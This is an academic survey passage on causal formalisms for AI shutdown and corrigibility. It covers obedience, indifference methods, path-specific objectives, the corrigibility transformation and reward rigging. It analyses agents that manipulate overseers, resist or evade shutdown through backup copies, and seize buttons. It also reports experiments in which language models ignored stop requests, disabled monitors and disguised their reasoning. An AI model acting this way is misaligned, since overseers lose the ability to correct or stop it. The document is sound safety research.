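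Benthall and Lujan's models use structural equations for problems with several decisions, including ones that repeat over time. In their introductory example, a consumer starts with balance b₁ and income y₁, spends c₁, and saves a₁ = b₁ + y₁ − c₁. The savings grow by a factor R to b₂ = R·a₁, and in the second period the consumer spends b₂ plus a second income. The best value of c₁ depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each spending plan, so the best plan is the same in any two models that agree on those distributions. Predicting the effect of a windfall that raises b₂ from outside requires the interventional reading. A consumer who has little to spend in the second period might ask how much they would have had if they had saved more. If the second income is uncertain and may depend on the amount saved, answering requires the counterfactual reading, because the question concerns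 the same person with the same luck.

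## Shutdown guarantees: obedience when asked and obedience if asked

An agent's incentives help predict what it will do, but an overseer may want a guarantee about the behaviour itself. Suppose an AI system has stopped every time its overseer asked it to. We cannot tell from this record whether it would also have stopped on the other occasions if asked. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, observes that control is a causal notion, because the overseer's instructions must affect what the agent does. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines obedience in both a causal and a purely probabilistic form, and proves what each guarantees.

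### The shutdown problem

In 2015, Soares and colleagues listed informal criteria for a *corrigible* agent, one that accepts correction. Such an agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems.

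Carey and Everitt's *shutdown problem* is an influence diagram in which one agent makes two decisions, D₁ and D₂. It contains a directed path, possibly with other variables in between:

D₁ ⇢ H ⇢ D₂ ⇢ S ⇢ U.

The agent may influence the human's request H through D₁, where H=0 is a request to shut down. D₂ is the agent's response. S=0 means that the agent and any subagents it has created have shut down. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. D₂ and S are separate variables, so the model can represent an agent that decides to stop but can't because copies it launched earlier keep running.

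In the paper's main example, a chatbot's user either values the conversation (L = 1) or would rather end it (L = 0), with equal probability. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user and then whether to keep running. The user's request H matches their values (H = L) unless the chatbot manipulates them, which reverses the request (H = 1 − L). The user gets a utility of 1 from a conversation they value, −1 from one they don't, and 0 after shutdown. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate the user and then obeys gives them an average utility of 1/2.

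Let U_{S=0} be the utility that results when someone sets S to 0 and leaves everything else alone, and let pa_H be what the human knows when deciding whether to make the request. For a policy π, Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- *Obedience*: P_π(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. The agent shuts down if anyone sets the request to 0, whether or not the human would have made it.
- *Vigilance*: H=0 in every situation where E_π[U | pa_H] < E_π[U_{S=0} | pa_H]. The human requests shutdown whenever it would be an improvement, and may also request it at other times.
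- *Caution*: E_π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down would not leave the human below the neutral level on average.

A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant with probability 1. It is *weakly* shutdown instructable if it meets the same conditions with obedience replaced by

P_π(S≠0, H=0) = 0,

which means that the agent never keeps running after a request that actually occurs. Only the full form refers to do(H=0).

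Obedience covers most of the informal criteria, since S=0 requires the request to get through and all subagents to stop. The definition only partly excludes manipulation. An instructable agent can't use threats or deception to avoid a shutdown that the human needs, but it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Soares and colleagues' criteria also concern what an agent *attempts*. Instructability concerns only behaviour and its consequences, so one can test for it without looking inside the agent.

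### Why an instructable policy is beneficial

Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if E_π[U] ≥ 0. Their Proposition 6 is that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. To see why, suppose that in some situation pa_H the policy did worse than shutdown:

E_π[U | pa_H] < E_π[U_{S=0} | pa_H].

A vigilant human would request shutdown in that situation, and an obedient agent would comply. But then S would already be 0, so setting it to 0 would change nothing, and the two sides would be equal. This contradiction means that the policy does at least as well as shutdown in every situation that can occur. Averaging over situations gives

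E_π[U] ≥ E_π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution.

The argument needs obedience only in cases where the human actually makes the request. The published proof assumes obedience under do(H=0), but immediately derives from it a statement about those cases. The weak condition implies the same statement, so weakly instructable policies are beneficial too. Whether a policy meets the weak condition depends only on the joint distribution of S and H, so the factorization reading is enough for this part of the theorem.

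Caution and vigilance depend on the effect of setting S=0, which a joint distribution doesn't determine. Despite the notation, they don't need the counterfactual reading, because the human's observations come before S and setting S can't change them. E_π[U_{S=0} | pa_H] is therefore the expected utility under do(S=0) given those observations. Even the policy reading is enough if D₂ alone determines S and affects utility only through S, since do(S=0) then has the same effect as a policy whose second decision is always to stop. But if copies of the agent keep running, no choice of D₂ produces S=0.

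### Caution misjudged from data

Suppose half of an agent's users have come to depend on it. Shutting it down would cost each of them 10 and would cost the other users nothing. The other users ask it to stop, and it does. The dependent users never ask, and it keeps running for them. Every shutdown on record was therefore harmless, and E[U | S=0] = 0. An auditor might conclude from this that the agent is cautious. But

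E[U | do(S=0)] = ½ × (−10) + ½ × 0 = −5,

so it is not.

The error can hide harm. Suppose the agent harms its dependent users, so that each loses 4 while it runs. They are still right not to ask for shutdown, because they would lose 10 if it shut down. The users are vigilant and the agent has obeyed every request. If it were also cautious, as the auditor believes, Proposition 6 would guarantee an average utility of at least 0. The actual average is ½ × (−4) + ½ × 0 = −2.

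In a second model that fits the same records, the users who never ask keep the agent running out of habit, and would lose nothing if someone shut it down. The agent is then cautious, since E[U | do(S=0)] is 0. But the users are not vigilant, because those who are losing 4 should have asked it to stop. Both models have the same joint distribution and the same average utility of −2, but caution fails in the first and vigilance fails in the second. The conditions that guarantee a beneficial policy are therefore causal, even though whether a policy is beneficial depends only on probabilities.

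### An agent that nobody asks to stop

If nobody ever requests shutdown, P_π(S≠0, H=0) is 0 whatever the agent would do in response to a request, so the weak condition holds trivially.

Suppose users get a utility of 1 while an agent runs and 0 after shutdown, and no one ever presses the shutdown button, whatever the agent does. The agent's policy is to stop if someone presses the button. In one model, the button works. In the other, pressing it also starts a backup copy, so S stays at 1 (still running). Since nobody presses the button, the two models have the same joint distribution under every policy. In both, the agent's policy is weakly instructable and beneficial. But the probability of shutdown under an intervention that presses the button, P_π(S=0 | do(H=0)), is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

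This pair shows that neither the factorization nor the policy reading is enough for full obedience. Obedience requires interventions only on the request, which an overseer can make by pressing the shutdown button as a drill.

### Alignment without obedience

An agent might also do what the human wants without waiting for instructions. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down in every situation where E_π[U | pa_H] < E_π[U_{S=0} | pa_H], whether or not the human asks. As in the proof above, shutting down would make the two sides equal, so an aligned policy is one that never does worse than shutdown in any situation the human can observe. Every instructable policy is aligned. By Proposition 8, a policy that is both aligned and cautious is beneficial. These results still depend on do(S=0), but not on the effect of the request.

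The chatbot can be aligned without being obedient. Suppose it manipulates the user into requesting the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they request. It then shuts down exactly when the user would rather end the conversation, and the average utility is 1/2, the same as for the obedient chatbot. Someone who recorded only the users' values, the shutdowns and the utility could not tell the two policies apart.

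Theorem 10 gives conditions under which every aligned policy is weakly instructable. The agent must be cautious, sometimes keep running, and be able to determine S through D₂. It must also be uncertain about the human's values. Roughly, this means that if the human may have requested shutdown or failed to be vigilant, the agent can't rule out that shutdown is better. The manipulating chatbot doesn't satisfy the uncertainty condition, because it can work out the user's values from the reversed request.

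If "better" in the uncertainty condition means better than the policy's own expected utility, as in the definition of alignment, then shutdown is never better than an aligned policy. An aligned policy could then satisfy the condition only if the human never made a request, and the theorem's conclusion would again be trivial.

### Changing the human's mind

*Non-obstruction* tests whether the human is really in control, in the sense that the agent would still serve them if they changed their mind. Carey and Everitt, who credit the idea to Alexander Turner, formalize it by replacing the function for U with g^U, which represents a change in the human's values, and the function for H with g^H, which represents the resulting change in their behaviour. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if E_π[U] ≥ E_π[U_{S=0}] after each of them.

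By their Theorem 14, a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance. One direction of the proof reuses the argument for Proposition 6. An obedient agent remains obedient after such a change, because do(H=0) overrides whatever function H had, and U comes too late to affect S. A weakly obedient agent may not remain weakly obedient, because the changed human may make requests in situations where the original human never did.

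For the other direction, suppose the agent would ignore a request in some situation. Carey and Everitt imagine a human who makes a request in that situation and incurs a penalty α whenever the agent ignores one. If α is large enough, the policy does worse than shutdown. The same argument, with a similar penalty, applies to policies that fail to ensure vigilance.

The faulty button shows the difference. Suppose the users start to want the agent shut down, because they now lose 1 while it runs, and begin pressing the button. Their utility is 0 if the button works and −1 if it starts a backup copy, even though the agent's past behaviour was the same in both cases.

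The manipulating chatbot fails even if only the user's values change. Suppose the user now wants only obedience, with a utility of 1 if S matches H and −1 otherwise. The chatbot always does the opposite of what the user requests, so the average utility is −1. Setting S=0 would match the request half the time and give an average of 0. The chatbot is therefore obstructive, although it was aligned with the original values. This calculation requires only the old joint distribution, because valuing the same events differently doesn't change how often they happen. Calculating the result of a change in the human's behaviour would require knowing the effect of H on S.

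"Preserving vigilance" is defined counterfactually, as requiring that whenever the human was vigilant before the change, they are still vigilant after it with the same background noise. The theorem shows that this counterfactual reading is unnecessary, because two models that give the same results under every intervention also match on obedience and vigilance, and therefore on non-obstruction under these changes.

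Non-obstruction does not require caution. The agent that stays in use by making its users dependent on it can pass the test if it would obey every request, because its average utility of −2 is better than the −5 that would follow shutdown.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It works whenever some policy satisfies all three, but it requires the effects of do(H=0) and do(S=0) under each policy and the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that a designer who had that function could maximize it directly. Indifference methods, covered in the next section, do not take the human's utility function as an input.

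### Testing obedience by making the request

A test of full obedience has to create requests instead of waiting for them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents built on language models. The experimenters cut a recorded session at a chosen point, insert a shutdown request, and see how the model responds. Because they decide when the request arrives, the test approximates do(H=0).

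In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests based on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent of those based on real developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. Four models never failed in 3,000 tests each on the developers' sessions, but even this can't establish the probability of 1 that Carey and Everitt require.

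The test also measures something slightly different from P_π(S=0 | do(H=0)). P_π covers the situations that the agent's own earlier decisions would produce, but the recorded session may come from another agent. A model also passes by declaring that it is stopping, which is evidence about D₂ rather than S, so the test would not detect a subagent that kept working.

In these tests, the models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0 to 23 per cent. The experimenters also hid unauthorized requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. The correct response was to carry on, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such runs, and Fable 5 in one. A practical definition of obedience should therefore intervene on an *authorized* request. This narrows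 the variable H, but the definition is still interventional.

### Other versions of the shutdown problem

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, requires agents to obey shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, such as when continuing would cause a catastrophe. Requests must therefore work in fewer situations, but the requirement still concerns what would happen if someone made one. Thorstad also drops an earlier formulation's rule against agents causing shutdown requests. Carey and Everitt's definitions contain no such rule, since a vigilant human may make unnecessary requests.

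Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares about outcomes may take a shutdown request as evidence that continuing is dangerous, and so prefer to stop. This inference uses the ordinary conditional probability of danger given H=0. It gives the agent a reason to obey requests that people make because of danger. But a drill is issued whether or not there is danger, so an agent that recognizes the drill loses this reason to stop. The argument therefore supports obedience on distribution better than it supports obedience under do(H=0).

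Another change is to give obedience absolute priority over the task. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that ordinary utilities can't express this priority. On an ordinary scale every penalty is finite, so a big enough reward for the task could always make it worth ignoring a request to stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related impossibility result for reward maximizers. Even then, the choice between the two forms of obedience matters. An agent whose first priority is to make P_π(S≠0, H=0) zero can do so by preventing requests, which doesn't help if the priority is obedience under do(H=0). *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separately requires that the agent neither block nor force activation of the shutdown mechanism.

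*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) replaces obedience with the condition that the agent should have no preference between lives of different lengths. For example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips might have to choose between allowing shutdown and giving up one paperclip to make shutdown less likely.

| Option | Short life | Long life | Expected paperclips |
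|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length and allows shutdown, because 1 paperclip is better than 0 and 3 are better than 2. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never resists when resisting gives a worse result at each length.

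These comparisons use only the probabilities of outcomes under each option, so the policy reading is enough. But the guarantee is also weaker, because it concerns what the agent would give up to avoid shutdown and doesn't ensure that the button works. The agent with the unpressed, faulty button could satisfy it.

Thorstad compares this way of choosing to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because you would be richer if you didn't, whether or not you go to jail. That argument is bad because it ignores how paying affects the chance of jail. In reply to a similar objection, Thornley says that the mistake depends on preferring one of the two outcomes to the other, and that the agent has no such preference between lives of different lengths. Thorstad considers that lack of preference a drawback in itself, because the agent would not favour a longer life however much more useful work it could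 do.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) removes the human's request and gives the agent shutdown as a goal. The agent can press its own shutdown button if it escapes from an inner sandbox. According to an informal theorem in the paper, developers will never create a dangerous AI if some lower level of capability is enough to escape and several other assumptions hold. Capabilities must not jump past that level, the agent must press the button, and people must not go on to build stronger AI afterwards. Without H, the theorem doesn't need do(H=0), but it does need an assumption about how developers would respond to a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* objects that no engineer can guarantee that response.

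## Indifference to the shutdown button: conditioning on the press or setting it

An agent that gains nothing by influencing its shutdown button has no reason to disable the button or to talk people out of pressing it. Designers use indifference methods to try to produce such an agent by adjusting what it maximizes. They supply a reward Rᴺ for the normal task and a reward Rˢ for shutting down after a press. Simply switching from Rᴺ to Rˢ when someone presses the button doesn't make the agent indifferent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that the agent will give up some reward to prevent a press if shutdown is worth too little to it, and to cause one if shutdown is worth too much.

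Two methods are meant to remove both incentives. Under *utility indifference*, the agent plans with expectations conditional on the state of the button. Under *causal indifference*, it plans as if someone had set the button from outside.

### Utility indifference

The agent takes a first action a, observes the button, and acts again. As before, H=0 is a press and H=1 is no press. Soares and colleagues define the agent's utility as

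U = Rᴺ if H=1, and U = Rˢ + f(a) if H=0,

with the correction

f(a) = E[Rᴺ | H=1; a] − E[Rˢ | H=0; a].

The correction depends only on the first action, so after a press the agent can do no better than maximize Rˢ, and it shuts down. Before the button is settled, the expected utility given a press is E[Rˢ | H=0; a] + f(a), which equals E[Rᴺ | H=1; a]. The expected utility given no press is the same, so overall

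E[U; a] = E[Rᴺ | H=1; a].

The agent therefore chooses its first action as though it knew that nobody would press the button.

### Managing the news

Suppose the world is good (normal reward 10) or bad (normal reward 0) with equal probability. If the agent does nothing, the overseer presses the button at random with probability 1/10. The agent can instead give up 1 unit of reward to build a mechanical arm that takes over the button and presses it exactly when the world is bad.

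| First action | Expected Rᴺ given no press | Expected Rᴺ with the button set to "not pressed" |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Pay 1 for the arm | 9 | 4 |

The utility-indifferent agent gives up some utility to have the arm. The arm doesn't change how often the world is bad, but with it in place, an unpressed button means that the world is good. In bad worlds the arm presses the button, and the correction then gives the agent the 9 it would have received in a good world. Setting the button to "not pressed", rather than conditioning on it, gives no evidence about the world, so the arm would only reduce the agent's utility.

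Soares and colleagues give a version with a coin and a free arm, which raises the expected utility from 5 to 10. They compare it to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after bad luck so that people press the button. It would also remove any mechanism that presses the button after good news, or try to change programmers who would press it then. So dropping the rule against causing shutdown requests, as Thorstad does, would not be enough to make the method acceptable.

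### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. In Carey and Everitt's formulation, causal indifference selects the policy that maximizes

E_π[Rᴺ | do(H=1)] + E_π[Rˢ | do(H=0)].

The agent's actions cannot affect H in either term, and the value of H is no evidence about earlier events. The agent does not give anything up to get the arm.

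*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes a physical way to produce these interventions. A hidden die jams the button with a tiny probability ε, presses it with the same probability, and otherwise does nothing. The agent receives Rᴺ if the die jams the button, Rˢ if the die presses it, and nothing otherwise. Because the die is independent of everything else, conditioning on its result is equivalent to setting the button. The agent must not be able to see the die, because if it could, it would have no reason to obey an ordinary press.

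We can apply the two-model test by comparing the arm with a machine that also costs 1. The machine makes the world good if the button is not pressed and bad if it is, and its presence causes the overseer to press with probability one half. The arm and the machine produce the same joint distribution of presses and rewards, so a utility-indifferent agent pays for either. With the button set to "not pressed", the arm is worth 4 and the machine 9, so a causally indifferent agent pays only for the machine. Utility indifference therefore needs only the policy reading, while causal indifference needs the interventional reading, though only for the button.

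Carey and Everitt use the same diagram for both methods, in which the first decision doesn't influence the button, and infer that neither agent has an incentive to control it. This is correct for causal indifference, but the arm is a counterexample for utility indifference. Suppose shutdown has Rˢ = 0, so that the correction for building the arm is 9. The agent then expects 9. If the overseer went on pressing at random as though there were no arm, the same agent would expect 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5, so influencing the button is worth 4.5 to it.

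Conditioning on the button's state is easily confused with setting it. *A shutdown problem proposal* describes a design with two subagents that must agree on each action. One maximizes the normal utility with the button set to "not pressed", and the other maximizes the shutdown utility with it set to "pressed". A commenter argued that the subagents would agree to manipulate the button, and gave three equally likely scenarios in which someone presses it, nobody presses it, or the AI gains control of it. Both subagents get a utility of 0 in the first two scenarios. When the AI has control, the normal subagent gets 6 and the shutdown subagent gets −6. If the AI then leaves the button alone instead of pressing it, the normal subagent's average given no press rises from 0 to 3, and the shutdown subagent's average given a press rises from −3 to 0. But the proposal sets the button from outside,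 which makes the averages 2 and −2 whatever the AI does. The commenter agreed that the argument had relied on conditioning.

### When conditioning gives the same answer as setting

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed the original method for a random event X that sets off explosives and destroys the AI. An AI indifferent to the explosion has no reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving. Armstrong calculates the correction separately for each possible history of the world up to X, which protects against managing the news. Suppose the arm fails to press the button in one bad world out of a hundred. In the history where the agent has paid and the world is bad, the correction compares pressed bad worlds with unpressed bad worlds, and both count as −1, so the arm is worth 4. Soares and colleagues' correction averages over good and bad worlds, which makes the arm worth about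 8.9.

Armstrong proves that histories can be averaged if X is independent of everything before it, and therefore recommends a quantum measurement. A button that responds to the state of the world doesn't meet this condition. Even separate corrections fail if the arm is perfectly reliable, because an unpressed button in a bad world then has probability zero and, as Armstrong warns, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Conditioning can replace intervention only if it accounts for everything that affects both the button and the reward, and if each relevant combination has nonzero probability.

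### What Carey and Everitt prove about each method

Carey and Everitt ask when each method yields a shutdown instructable policy, one that is obedient and cautious and ensures vigilance. For both methods, they set Rˢ to −k if the agent fails to shut down and to 0 otherwise, for a large enough k.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Holds under every policy whose first decision is best given no press | Holds under every policy that is best for the causal objective |
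| Caution | Holds under every policy | Holds under every policy that is best for the causal objective |
| Obedience | Remains possible after any first decision that is best given no press | Some policy is obedient |
| Chance of each instruction | Positive under every policy | No condition |
| Result | Weakly instructable | Fully instructable |

The last two rows reflect the difference between conditioning on the press and setting it. If the overseer never presses the button, E[Rˢ | H=0] is undefined, and so is the correction. Even when presses occur, the penalty applies only to disobeying those presses, which gives the weak guarantee. The expectation under do(H=0) exists whether or not anyone presses the button.

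The proof for causal indifference shows that a large enough penalty k makes every disobedient policy score lower than an obedient one. Suppose the expected normal reward always lies between −B and B, and a policy ignores an imposed request with probability p. That policy scores at most B − kp, while an obedient policy scores at least −B, so the obedient policy scores higher if k is greater than 2B/p. For B = 10 and p = 0.01, this threshold is 2,000. The model has finitely many policies, so one value of k is enough for all of them.

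The difference in the obedience row has another source, the correction term. Suppose an agent is writing software for construction machinery, and leaving out the stop function saves 0.1. A utility-indifferent agent leaves it out, because any loss in E[Rˢ | H=0] raises the correction by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept any such loss for any gain in normal reward, however small. A causally indifferent agent receives no correction, so it includes the stop function.

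The two changes can be made separately. Removing the correction preserves the ability to shut down, so an agent that maximized E[Rᴺ | H=1] + E[Rˢ | H=0] would include the stop function, but it would still pay for the arm. Replacing conditioning with intervention prevents managing the news, so an agent that kept the correction but calculated it with do(H=1) and do(H=0) would refuse the arm, but it would leave out the stop function.

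### What setting the button doesn't fix

Taylor found two problems with causal indifference, one of which is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose the overseer tries to press the button half the time and the button almost always works. A ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the button's final state differs from what the overseer tried to do. The agent calculates the ticket's value as if the button were set from outside. In that calculation the two differ half the time, so the ticket seems to be worth 0.5. If both rewards count money, the agent buys the ticket and almost always loses 0.4.

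The other problem is that people may have a second way to stop the agent, such as bombing it if the button fails. The agent plans for cases in which people tried to press the button but it stayed up, so it has a reason to prevent the bombing, for example by manipulating them. Taylor attributes both problems to the agent ignoring the ordinary connection between the button and what people intend.

The causal agent also ignores warnings. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* presents an earlier version of the method by Taylor and Chris Olah. A comment on it describes an agent that sees a fair coin flip and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 1 if it isn't. The best policy makes a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for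 an average of 1.5. The causal agent treats the coin as irrelevant to the button and always makes paperclips, for an average of 1. One reply defended this as what the method is meant to do. The commenter answered that an agent should be able to begin a safe shutdown when it sees people preparing to stop it.

For a similar reason, the agent has no motive to inform its overseer. If sending a report lowers utility by 0.1 and otherwise only helps the overseer decide whether to press, the agent loses 0.1 by sending it, whichever way the button is set. Utility indifference doesn't reliably motivate reporting either. It rewards the report if the overseer would press in worlds with low normal reward, but rewards hiding the same facts if the overseer would press in worlds with high normal reward.

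Carey and Everitt give an example in which both methods fail. Manipulating the user raises the agent's normal reward and may stop the user from requesting a shutdown they need. Both agents manipulate the user and then obey whatever request they receive. The user's average utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutdown. Both propositions exclude this case by assuming vigilance, which neither method ensures.

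The agent's incentives also depend on which variable is set. If H is the overseer's finger on the button, the agent has a reason to keep the wiring intact, because a broken wire would prevent shutdown under do(H=0). If H is the signal that reaches the agent, setting H bypasses the wiring, so the agent has no reason to protect it. *Stop button towards a causal solution* intervenes on an earlier variable, whether people want to press the button. A critic imagines an agent that locks the doors to its button. The agent explains that it heeds only wishes that arise from an "act-of-god-style" intervention, and that these people want to stop it because of what it is doing.

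### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* extends the idea from a button to any *delicate* variable Z, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are an example. The designer chooses a default action ā and scores each action a by

U_{a, Z_ā},

which is the utility that results if the agent takes a while Z has the value it would have had under ā, with the same background noise. Training an agent on this score removes its instrumental control incentive on Z.

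In one test, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that plans with the person's position held fixed takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it ignores only its own influence on the person's position.

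Carey and Everitt classify causal indifference as a special case in which the designer blocks the path from the first decision to the button. But causal indifference sets H to a constant, while the general objective sets Z to a value that depends on the noise, which can require the counterfactual reading. To see why, suppose that in the lock and key example from the discussion of instrumental control, pressing the start button now earns 0.5 and a key that fits still earns 1. Pressing doesn't change the lock's code in the first model but does in the second, and no experiment can distinguish the two models.

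Suppose the designer treats the key as delicate and makes "don't press" the default. Not pressing then scores 1 in both models. Pressing scores 1.5 in the first model, where the default key still fits, and 0.5 in the second, where it doesn't, so the trained agent presses only in the first model.

The paper reports that, beyond a single time step, these effects can't be identified from experiments without further assumptions. It suggests simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or holding Z at its current value. Holding Z fixed needs only the interventional reading, but is accurate only if Z would have changed little anyway.

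An agent can still influence the delicate variable without an incentive to do so. In a simulated recommender system, all three approximations slowed the change in users' preferences but didn't stop it. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. The objective is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects on it are unlikely to do harm.

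### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes refusal one of the agent's own options. Every action a comes in two versions: a₀ refuses any shutdown or other change of goal requested through an approved channel, and a₁ accepts it. The agent is then rewarded according to

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a₀) if i = 0,

where s is the current state, δ is a small bonus, and Q(s, a₀) is the predicted long-run value, under the original goal, of taking the action and refusing. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and gives no weight to later rewards. It therefore picks the action that would be best if it were going to refuse, and then accepts in order to collect the bonus.

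This agent does not buy the arm. If it refused every shutdown, it would experience the bad worlds as well as the good ones, so the arm would be worth 4, compared with 5 for doing nothing. It also declines the machine, which the causally indifferent agent would buy. The press makes the world bad, and refusing to shut down doesn't undo the press, so the machine is also worth 4.

Refusal is an action the agent can take, so the policy reading determines Q(s, a₀) without specifying what would happen if the button were set from outside. The value still has to be learned, and records of an agent that always accepts are not evidence of what refusal would lead to. Hudson's training method therefore makes the "accept" action take effect only with some probability, so that the agent experiences refusals.

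Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives no incentive to resist updates and does not reduce performance before the first request. The result requires that the original goal place no value on which goal the agent has, and that the same action have the same consequences whichever goal the agent holds. Refusal must also cause no damage. If people would respond to a refusal with bombs, Q(s, a₀) includes the damage, and the agent again has a reason to prevent their resistance. Vigilance and caution must come from the original goal. An extension penalizes creating agents that would resist updates, but the designer must be able to list the actions that create them.

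Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models were given coding tests they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of runs with the ordinary goal and 1 per cent with the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They cheated in about 90 per cent of runs under either goal, which is expected because the transformation changes only how an agent responds to correction.

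## Learning a reward function from people: rigging and influence

Indifference methods start from rewards already written down, and the button only determines which of them counts. Designers often can't write down the reward they want, so they have the agent learn it from people. If the agent acts to maximize that reward while learning it, people's answers affect its score, and it may gain by steering those answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions meant to exclude this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the expected learned reward function is the same under every policy. It is *uninfluenceable* if the learned reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The next section covers the separate problem of tampering with a reward function that designers have already supplied.

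### A child asks for career advice

In the paper's running example, a child who can't decide between banking and medicine asks one parent, either the mother (M) or the father (F). The child hears "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D) and adopts the matching reward function, R_B or R_D. Banking is assumed to be easier to succeed in, so R_B pays 10 and R_D pays 1.

In general, an agent takes n actions and receives n observations, which together form a complete history hₙ. A reward function R assigns a number to every complete history. A learning process ρ assigns each reward function a probability P(R | hₙ, ρ) given the complete history. For the child, the histories MB and FB make R_B certain, and MD and FD make R_D certain. The agent also has a prior ξ over possible environments μ, each of which gives the probability of every observation after every history and action. The value of a policy π is

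V(π) = Σ P(hₙ | π, ξ) · Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) R(hₙ),

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The agent's score therefore comes from whichever reward function it ends up with.

Both conditions can now be stated exactly. Let e_ρ(hₙ) = Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) R be the average of the reward functions that the agent might have learned after hₙ, weighted by their probabilities. This average is itself a reward function. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history hₘ, the sum

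Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) e_ρ(hₙ)

is the same for every policy π. It is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η, giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | hₙ, ξ),

where the sum runs over environments. On this definition, the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent's actions can affect how much it learns about a fixed fact, but its average belief after looking must equal its belief before. Some unriggable processes can still be influenced, as the child's case shows.

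### Three priors over the parents' answers

The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The paper considers three priors over them.

| Prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The child's learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ₁, parents agree: BB or DD, each with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
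| ξ₂, parents independent: all four, each with probability 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| ξ₃, parents opposed: BD for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents disagree, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. If they agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the environment, and either parent can report it. The rule η assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD.

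If the parents' answers are independent, the average reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But no rule η can produce this process. If the mother says "banker", the environment is BB or BD and the child is certain of R_B, so η must assign R_B to BD. If the father says "doctor", the environment is BD or DD and the child is certain of R_D, so η must assign R_D to BD, which contradicts the first case.

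### What the other parent would have said

The priors ξ₁ and ξ₂ form a pair for the two-model test. For any policy, every history has the same probability under both priors, and the child learns the same reward function from each history. But the process is uninfluenceable under ξ₁ and influenceable under ξ₂, because the priors differ in what the other parent would have said. When the mother has said "banker", the father would have said the same with probability 1 under ξ₁ and probability 1/2 under ξ₂. The priors differ in no other way.

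Experiments on the question and the answer can't distinguish the two, because the child asks only once. Uninfluenceability therefore needs the counterfactual reading. Unriggability needs only the policy reading, because its formula contains only the learning process and the probabilities of histories under each policy.

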